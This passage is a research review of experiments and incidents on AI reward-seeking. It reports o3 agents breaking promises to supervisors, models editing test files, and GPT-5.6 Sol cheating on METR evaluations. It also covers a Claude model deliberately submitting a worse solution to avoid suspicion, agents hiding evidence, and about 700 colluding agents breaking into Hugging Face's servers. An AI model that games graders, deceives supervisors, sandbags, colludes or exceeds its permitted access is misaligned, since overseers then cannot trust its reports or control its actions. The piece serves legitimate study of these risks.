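To avoid this problem, Højmark and colleagues changed their models' beliefs before the test. They had a language model write documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, from an imaginary world in which some claim was true. They then fine-tuned the model they were testing to predict these documents. Each imaginary world had about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens.

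Outcome devaluation experiments in rats have a similar design, but the rat's nausea doesn't involve the lever, whereas fine-tuning changes the same weights that produce the model's behaviour. To reduce the risk of teaching the behaviour directly, the researchers described only what each party preferred and never showed an AI acting on those preferences. They still had to assume that fine-tuning changed little besides the beliefs, and they didn't check this on a broad range of unrelated prompts.

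The tests started with coding style choices that have no right answer. In Python, for instance, a programmer can build a list with a compact expression called a list comprehension or with a loop that adds one item at a time. If a model starts to write comprehensions after learning that its grader rewards them, it might be trying to please the grader.

It might also have inferred that users want comprehensions. In an early experiment, a model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership made this kind of inference. After reading documents about a fictional European law that required comprehensions, it reasoned that the leadership would want to comply, so it wrote comprehensions.

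The researchers therefore gave each model two opposite beliefs at once. They fine-tuned one copy on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another copy on documents in which the preferences are the other way round. Their measure of reward-seeking is the difference between the two copies:

gap = log-odds(share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − log-odds(share of comprehensions when users prefer them)

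The log-odds of a share *p* is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If the first copy writes comprehensions 90 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, the gap is 2.2 − (−0.85), or about 3. A model that sided with users would have a negative gap. Log-odds are useful because a share near 0 or 100 per cent has little room to move. A rise from 98 to 99 per cent doubles the odds, while a rise from 50 to 60 per cent multiplies them by only 1.5.

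A gap of zero is harder to interpret. The model may care about neither party's preference, weigh both equally, or have failed to recall the documents while coding. The researchers had to revise their procedure many times before it worked reliably, so a small gap in a new model might only mean that the procedure needs more work.

### Does the gap find a known aim?

The researchers first tried the method on models whose aims they had chosen. They trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please users, another to please graders and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. For each version, they told the original model to act for one party and kept the attempts in which it did. They then had the model rewrite the reasoning in those attempts so that pleasing that party appeared to be its own wish, and fine-tuned it on the result.

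On short Python tasks, every version favoured the party it had learned to please. When the grader's preference conflicted with the user's, the grader-pleasing version wrote comprehensions 81 percentage points more often if the grader preferred them than if the user did. But on three other sets of coding tasks, the user-pleasing version slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that version rather than to the method, because the original model already favoured the grader and the user-pleasing version had learned its new aim least well of the three. When they asked directly which party it served, the user-pleasing version named users 82 per cent of the time, while the grader-pleasing version named the grader 99 per cent of the time.

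This explanation is plausible, since training did move the user-pleasing version towards users relative to the original model. It also means the best evidence for the method comes from models with strong, simple aims. A small amount of fine-tuning may have given these models a surface habit of invoking one party, which could be easier to detect than a tendency developed through long reinforcement learning.

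### The grader's pull grew during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints from o3's training, taken before any safety training. They compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional European law. The law served as a control because it should matter little to a model writing code. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover all six pairings of the four parties, three matters of style and both directions of belief.

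Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoint against all three rivals, while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. If the later checkpoint were simply better at absorbing or remembering documents, those other gaps should have widened too. The size of the increase varied. It was clear on short Python tasks, but the evidence was mixed on exercises in which an agent works on realistic programs.

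Quotation marks and loops matter little, so the researchers also tested honesty. In the test they call Broken Promises, an agent needs a file-editing tool to finish its task, and it can get access only by promising a supervisor that it will never use the tool. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing tasks at any cost and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other, the two preferences were swapped. The agents broke their promise at these rates:

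| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Swapping the beliefs multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 early in training and by about 68 late. The late checkpoint followed the grader's preference under both sets of beliefs. An agent that served its developers would have shown the opposite pattern, keeping its promise when the leadership wanted honesty.

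The model's 87 per cent was close to its rate before any fine-tuning on the documents. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour almost completely, but learning that the grader rewarded finishing made little difference. The simplest explanation is that the model already assumed its graders wanted it to finish, because so much of its training had been on tasks it had to finish.

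In one example, the model recalled a passage about the leadership treating any lie as a failure. It then reasoned that admitting it couldn't do the task wouldn't pass, because the grader would run tests and they would fail. So it made the promise and used the tool anyway. The researchers chose this example because it was clear, and the measured rates are better evidence than the transcript.

The scenarios in the documents resembled the Broken Promises test, which may have made the connection easy to draw. A different honesty test, based on falsified reports, also showed a small gap early in training and a large one late. But the trend comes from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short tasks, and each rate comes from a single fine-tuned copy. The researchers repeated one fine-tuning five times on a smaller model, using largely overlapping documents and an earlier version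 of the procedure. The results stayed within 6 percentage points of each other, which suggests that the largest differences weren't due to chance.

### Models trained to cheat

Reward hacking and reward-seeking can occur separately. A model could learn to mark hard tests as "skip" without ever considering who grades it, and a reward-seeker with a good grader might never need to cheat. Højmark and colleagues expected that a model with a broad tendency to hack would often be a reward-seeker too, and they tested this on two models trained by others.

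Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 with reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The reward depended on passing tests, and nobody penalized how a model passed them. Both models learned to edit the test files.

On short Python tasks, the effect of the grader's preference on gpt-oss-120b's use of comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 percentage points, averaged over the three rivals. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15 points. This agrees with Redwood's earlier observation that gpt-oss-120b learned to hack faster and reasoned about reward more openly. The fictional documents were about an "OpenAI grader", which may have affected Kimi less because it comes from a Chinese company.

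The documents never mentioned editing test files, and the models also changed their coding style to suit a grader they had only read about, so they had learned something more general than how to edit test files. However, these two models had been trained on tasks where cheating was rewarded, so the results show that reinforcement learning can produce strong reward-seeking but not how often ordinary training does.

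### Grader awareness that models don't write down

Researchers can also check a model's internal activity for signs that it is aware of a grader, without giving it any new beliefs. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes early versions of the model that speculated about what a grader would probably check and adjusted their answers to match. A monitor of internal activity also found these signs in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

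Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two products built on the same weights, reports a study of a different version of that model on coding tasks from its training. The researchers used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that describes in words what the network's activity at a given token represents. Its descriptions are sometimes made up, so the researchers checked them against a simpler measure. They recorded how the network's activity changed when they wrote in a prompt that the assistant was in training and that someone would grade its code, then looked for the same change in real episodes. The two methods broadly agreed.

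Grader awareness was most common on tasks where a model could easily exploit an AI grader, and it became more common on those tasks during training. Usually the model seemed only to expect a grade, but the descriptions suggested that it was sometimes working out how its actions would look to the grader. It almost never wrote this down, and a monitor that read only its written reasoning flagged far fewer episodes.

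To test whether this awareness affected behaviour, the researchers suppressed the corresponding pattern in the network's activity while the model worked. The model was then less likely to flag trivial decisions as judgement calls, advertise its good conduct, or announce that it was following the user's instructions. It also earned less reward from the graders that judged its behaviour. The more closely the suppressed pattern resembled the idea of exploiting an AI judge, the more reward the model lost.

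This is causal evidence, like the experiment that redirected a maze agent by changing its internal signal for cheese, but the effect was modest. Suppressing grader awareness mostly changed how the model presented its work and had little effect on its programs. Anthropic did not see a serious increase in misbehaviour, and does not consider the results a cause for concern about the model's alignment. The researchers did not test whether strengthening grader awareness would make the model cheat more.

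The model showed little grader awareness in records of real work inside the company. When the researchers rewrote training prompts to look more like real work, the three habits became less common, but grader awareness fell only a little. So something about the training prompts besides grader awareness must also have triggered the habits.

### Have any models met Turner's criteria?

Turner doesn't count reward hacking as evidence of a reward optimizer. He points to a 2024 study in which Anthropic gradually nudged Claude towards modifying its own reward function. By his count, Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials, although the function was plainly broken.

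That study is weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable and have been through much more reinforcement learning. It also tested only whether a model would alter its reward. As Turner acknowledges, a model could choose its actions for the sake of reward without altering it. He knew of no experimental data on that, but the contrastive study provides some.

Turner has published conditions under which he would accept that his prediction had failed. A published result would have to show a system that meets all three of them:

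| Turner's condition | o3 checkpoints before safety training | Redwood's reward hackers |
|---|---|---|
| Given a clear choice, it takes reward without the task over the task without reward more than 70% of the time, across diverse tasks | It sometimes did so with the number prompts, which are only one kind of task | Not tested |
| This came from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximize reward or demonstrations of doing so | Yes, for the behaviour observed | Probably, though the tasks left the tests open to editing |
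| It tries to influence the reward signal itself | It looked for graders and read them | Arguably yes, since it edited the tests that decided its reward |

The 87 per cent rate of broken promises is above Turner's threshold, but the test doesn't meet his first condition, because the agent finished the task, believed it would earn the reward, and gave up its honesty. The coding style tests don't meet the condition either, because a program works equally well with single or double quotation marks. The number prompts do offer the right choice, since the model has to disobey the user to satisfy the grader, but they are only one kind of toy problem.

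Editing test files is closer to tampering than to finding an unintended solution, and Turner's own example of reward optimization is an AI that overwrites its reward function. But a model could learn to edit tests out of habit, without wanting reward. To show that it wants reward, researchers would have to make it choose between finishing the work without reward and collecting the reward without doing the work, across many kinds of task.

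So the 2026 results don't refute Turner's prediction, although they make it look less certain. The prediction also sets a demanding standard for reward seeking. An agent that lies to a supervisor because it thinks its grader will approve is a problem for its developers even if it would never tamper with its own reward function.

Turner's second prediction was that if a reward optimizer appeared, it would be because of text about misbehaving AIs. To refute this, researchers would also have to show that the behaviour had another cause, perhaps by reproducing it in a model that had never read about reinforcement learning or reward hacking. The o3 and Redwood experiments can't rule out that text as the cause, since their models started from ordinary pretraining.

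### Habits, excuses and ordinary inference

Some critics accept that models adapt to their beliefs about graders but doubt that this explains most of their bad behaviour. One critic distinguishes reflexes instilled by reward from the flexible pursuit of reward. When a user tells a model that he dislikes how it makes work look more successful than it was, the model will agree and then do it again. If it were trying to satisfy him, or even to impress a careless judge of his satisfaction, it should adapt to what he said. Its behaviour is more like the habit of an overtrained rat pressing a lever.

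This critic adds that a model that sought reward everywhere would be much harder to work with than today's models, since it would keep trying strategies that are rewarded only in training. A researcher who worked on both OpenAI studies replied that people encounter reward hacking in everyday coding, and that nobody had claimed it happens all the time. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking relative to a kind of task, so the two sides can agree on their results and still disagree about how much of a model's ordinary behaviour those results explain.

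The same critic objects to the idea of metagaming and argues that any capable model has to infer where its input came from and what the writer wanted, so noticing an artificial scenario is just good reading comprehension. The researcher conceded that the concept is rough. OpenAI describes metagaming as broadly useful reasoning that is harmless in itself. The danger is that a model may behave well only because it thinks someone is checking, and behave differently when it thinks nobody is.

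Another suggestion is that models talk about graders to excuse themselves. A model that has learned both to be decent and to finish its tasks no matter what might reconcile the two by deciding that the grader must want it to break the rules. This fits some of o3's reasoning, in which it occasionally concluded that a test rewarded violating an explicit constraint, even after correctly working out how the test would be graded. But excuses can't explain why a model that believes its grader likes single quotation marks starts to use them, because there is nothing to excuse. They also don't explain why Claude earned less reward when Anthropic's researchers suppressed its grader awareness.

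### As an end or as a means

A model that seeks reward might want the grader's approval for its own sake, or as a means to something else, because a model that scores well is less likely to be modified and more likely to gain influence. Both kinds of model would follow the grader in the contrastive test, and Højmark and colleagues say their definition doesn't distinguish between them.

The difference matters when oversight weakens. A model that seeks approval for its own sake might cheat whenever it could fool the grader, and in the extreme case might try to control the grading. A model with another aim could behave perfectly while its developers could still correct it and stop once they couldn't.

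Readers of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* disagreed about which kind of model o3 had been before its safety training. One thought the number prompts tested honesty, because a model hiding a long-term aim would not reveal its bad behaviour for a trivial reward. On this view, a model that did reveal it probably just wanted reward.

The post's author replied that taking the bait had no obvious downside for the model. The model had been through little training to appear well behaved, and it could reasonably expect that its developers wouldn't retrain it heavily for cheating on a toy problem. It might also have learned, in pursuit of a long-term aim, to chase reward as a rule of thumb, which it could follow without thinking about the aim. The author did not believe that this model was pursuing a hidden plan, since it couldn't manage long tasks. But its reasoning about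 what its testers wanted was so convoluted that it could support almost any interpretation, and the author concluded that "we can't tell what it is".

In August 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment that produced a clearer case. Researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on a large and varied set of real reward hacks. The model then took actions that it believed would earn a high reward in the current episode, even when they were harmful, deceptive or plainly against the wishes of the user or developer. It appeared to behave well when nothing suggested that it would be graded. The researchers concluded that it seemed to want reward in the current episode for its own sake, and they found no sign of longer-term aims.

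We would expect a reward-seeking model to behave well when nothing suggests it will be graded, if it falls back on its earlier training, but a model with a hidden aim might do the same. Better evidence for the researchers' interpretation comes from using the model as a monitor to detect its own reward hacks. A model with a longer-term aim might have covered them up, but this one did not. However, the researchers had deliberately trained the model on hacks, so its aims may differ from those of a model that acquires reward-seeking as a side effect.

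A better test would make a model choose between getting a good grade now and protecting its future. The quiz in which a high score blocks deployment comes close. A model that cared only about its score would answer as well as it could, while one that wanted to be deployed would do badly on purpose. The released o3 did badly on purpose in about a tenth of cases, and seemed at least partly motivated by the effect on its deployment or abilities. In the rest, it may have cared only about the score, been honest, or decided that an unseen grader wanted an honest attempt.

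## Observation of systems in use: cheating and the motives behind it

Højmark and colleagues could tell whether a model followed the grader or the user because they had chosen what each copy believed. When a model does real work, or takes a test meant to measure something else, nobody has arranged its beliefs, so observers can only record what it did, read what it wrote, and try to infer the motive.

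### Cheating on a test of ability

In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR usually reports a model's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR tested the model on more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

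METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. It counts as cheating any case in which a model raises its score by exploiting faults in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task forbids. On some tasks the model dug out hidden information about the tests or the expected answer. The result depended mostly on what METR did with these attempts:

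| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The last estimate is more than 20 times the first. Leaving the attempts out doesn't solve the problem, because METR then had no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR regards none of the three figures as a robust measurement. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities of public models were getting harder to measure.

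METR defines cheating by what a model does, regardless of its motive. Even the frequency of cheating is hard to measure, since METR believes that it depends partly on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks. Other tests support this. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had a cheating rate of 11 per cent and Grok 78 per cent on CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 4.1 per cent for the same Claude model in scenarios from the security company Gray Swan, so neither number can be taken as the rate at which Claude cheats in general.

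Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that plain instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes control the cheating. A model that cheats less after such an instruction may at first have misunderstood what the task allowed, or it may have concluded that the grader would now mark cheating down.

METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR might worry more about a later model with far fewer visible faults, because it could have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had also told METR of incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

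METR did this work under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI reviewed the text before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### How often models reason about graders in everyday use

In its study of metagaming, OpenAI also sampled ordinary traffic. Reviewers confirmed reasoning about graders or oversight in about 0.01 per cent of conversations inside the company with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in about 0.03 per cent of the assistant's turns in ChatGPT. The model did not show awareness that it was in real use in any of the confirmed cases.

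The two samples don't show that ChatGPT does this three times as often as Codex, because they came from different models and a conversation can contain many turns. If ChatGPT conversations averaged ten replies and each confirmed reply came from a different conversation, about 0.3 per cent of conversations would contain one.

Both rates are better read as minimums. Reviewers saw only the cases that an earlier step had flagged, so they could remove false alarms but could not find cases that step had missed. The rates also leave out reasoning that a model never writes down. On tests meant to bring out reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two checkpoints of o3 wrote about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but chose a final action aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent, so each checkpoint chose such an action without mentioning the grader in at least 7 per cent of transcripts.

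We can't correct the everyday rates by the same proportion, because ordinary requests rarely give a model a choice between the grader and the user. The low rates also don't hold for every kind of work, as o3's results on the impossible coding task show.

### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark of computer-security tasks. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of these went on to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had designed the test to study the agents' motives.

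Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) conclude in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the attack seemed mainly to be an attempt to understand how the tasks' automatic scorer worked. Cotra (2026) writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had expected to find agents stealing answer keys. The agents had already found a shortcut to the correct answers, but they thought the scorer would reject an answer obtained that way.

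The investigators had an AI system label the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several, and these were among the most common:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
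| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Getting information about the scorer was the main reason for about 60 of the 100, and finding solutions or records was the main reason for about 30. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, produced these labels. Wijk and colleagues found that it often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading, so the labels may be too charitable. They had no time to check the labels in detail.

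Even if the labels are right, they show only what the agents hoped to find at Hugging Face, not why they were so determined to fool a scorer.

### Four motives that fit

The agents may have been pursuing a high score, and one of their mistakes is good evidence for this. OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its answer, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark and believed that the scorer would check, so they spent days trying to get past a check that did not exist. Their behaviour followed their beliefs about the grader, as the definition of reward-seeking requires.

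It is less clear whose score the agents cared about. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempt, to get information for the others. Many of these agents thought the scorer would fail them anyway, so they had little to lose. Agents also shared discoveries freely when sharing had no clear benefit for their own task, which an agent that cared only about its own score had little reason to do.

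A reader of Cotra's essay suggested a simpler motive, that "the system is trying very hard to complete the task". The benchmark accidentally included impossible tasks, which many of the agents were given, and an agent that will not give up on an impossible task has to look for another way. But the agents were not following the task as literally specified, because their instructions required one particular method and warned that any other would fail. One agent noted that the attack was outside the scope of its task, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A looser aim, such as getting the task marked as done by any means, fits their behavior better, but it is hard to distinguish from wanting the score.

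Habit could explain why agents joined the attack so readily. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. According to OpenAI, agents had also been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. Many agents joined without a clear idea of how the attack would help them, as we would expect if working with others and persisting had become habits. But the agents also kept inventing new approaches and dropping those that failed, unlike an overtrained rat pressing a lever, so their planning might need a different explanation.

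The agents may also have been imitating stories, since language models are trained on a great deal of fiction and speculation about machines that band together. These agents called themselves a "collective", reacted to finding other agents with "OH MY GOD!", and asked one volunteer to accept "permadeath", a word from video games. However, a model can describe almost any plan in language borrowed from its training text, so the wording is weak evidence about where the plan came from.

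An agent can also have more than one of these motives. It might join out of habit and then work out carefully how to raise its score. The 700 agents may not all have had the same reason.

### Telling the motives apart

Researchers could separate these explanations by repeating the test with one thing changed:

| Change | Result that would favour one motive |
|---|---|
| Convince the agents that nobody will score their work | If they lose interest in the scorer, they were pursuing the score |
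| Offer a choice between solving the task without credit and getting credit for a fake | If they solve the task, they wanted to complete it |
| Compare versions of the model from before and after particular training tasks | If the behaviour appears after tasks that rewarded it, and continues when it no longer pays, it is a habit |
| Use a model whose training text left out stories about rogue AIs | If the behaviour becomes much rarer, imitation was important |

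The second test is close to Turner's choice between the task and the reward, and it needs a task the agent can do. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs are impossible to break into by the intended method. An agent with such a task had no honest way to pass, so we can't tell from its cheating whether it would have preferred one. The existing records might show whether agents with solvable tasks cheated just as readily. If they did, that would be much better evidence that they cared about the score rather than the work.

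Researchers need training records to test whether the behaviour is a habit. The investigators did not examine these records because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that investigators try to trace such behaviour to particular reinforcement learning runs.

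It may be too late to repeat the test with the model mainly responsible. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI has since deactivated. The investigators could not query it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either.

### Which cases come to light

Incident reports show that agents do cheat, cooperate without permission and hide what they have done, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens, because people report what is unusual. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. METR collected them for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and has added new ones since. In 25 of the 44, the agent both went beyond what it was supposed to do and tried to conceal something.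 The share among all misbehaving agents may be lower, because an agent that lies is more likely to be reported than one that quietly deletes the wrong file.

Successful deception, by contrast, lowers the count. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of a Claude model that obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Without that remark, the solution would have looked like honest work with a few faults.

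The rate of participation in the Hugging Face attack depends heavily on which agents we count. The 700 attackers were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched. But of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in. The first rate includes agents that may never have found the board, so it probably understates how willing the agents were to join. The second comes from agents that were already cheating together and reading one another's messages, and nearly all of them were copies of one model, so it is closer to a single observation of a group than to 533 separate observations.

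Developers also control much of what outsiders learn. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but say their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and editing decisions.

In October 2026, The Insider's *Исследователи нашли в системе мониторинга OpenAI уязвимость* cited an earlier Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had used a German-language wiki to share ways of cheating on tasks and hiding what they did. It also gives METR's estimate that OpenAI's monitoring covered only 75 to 94 per cent of the internal traffic of agents running on its stronger models. So even OpenAI, which sees far more than any outsider, would be counting incidents in only part of what its agents do.
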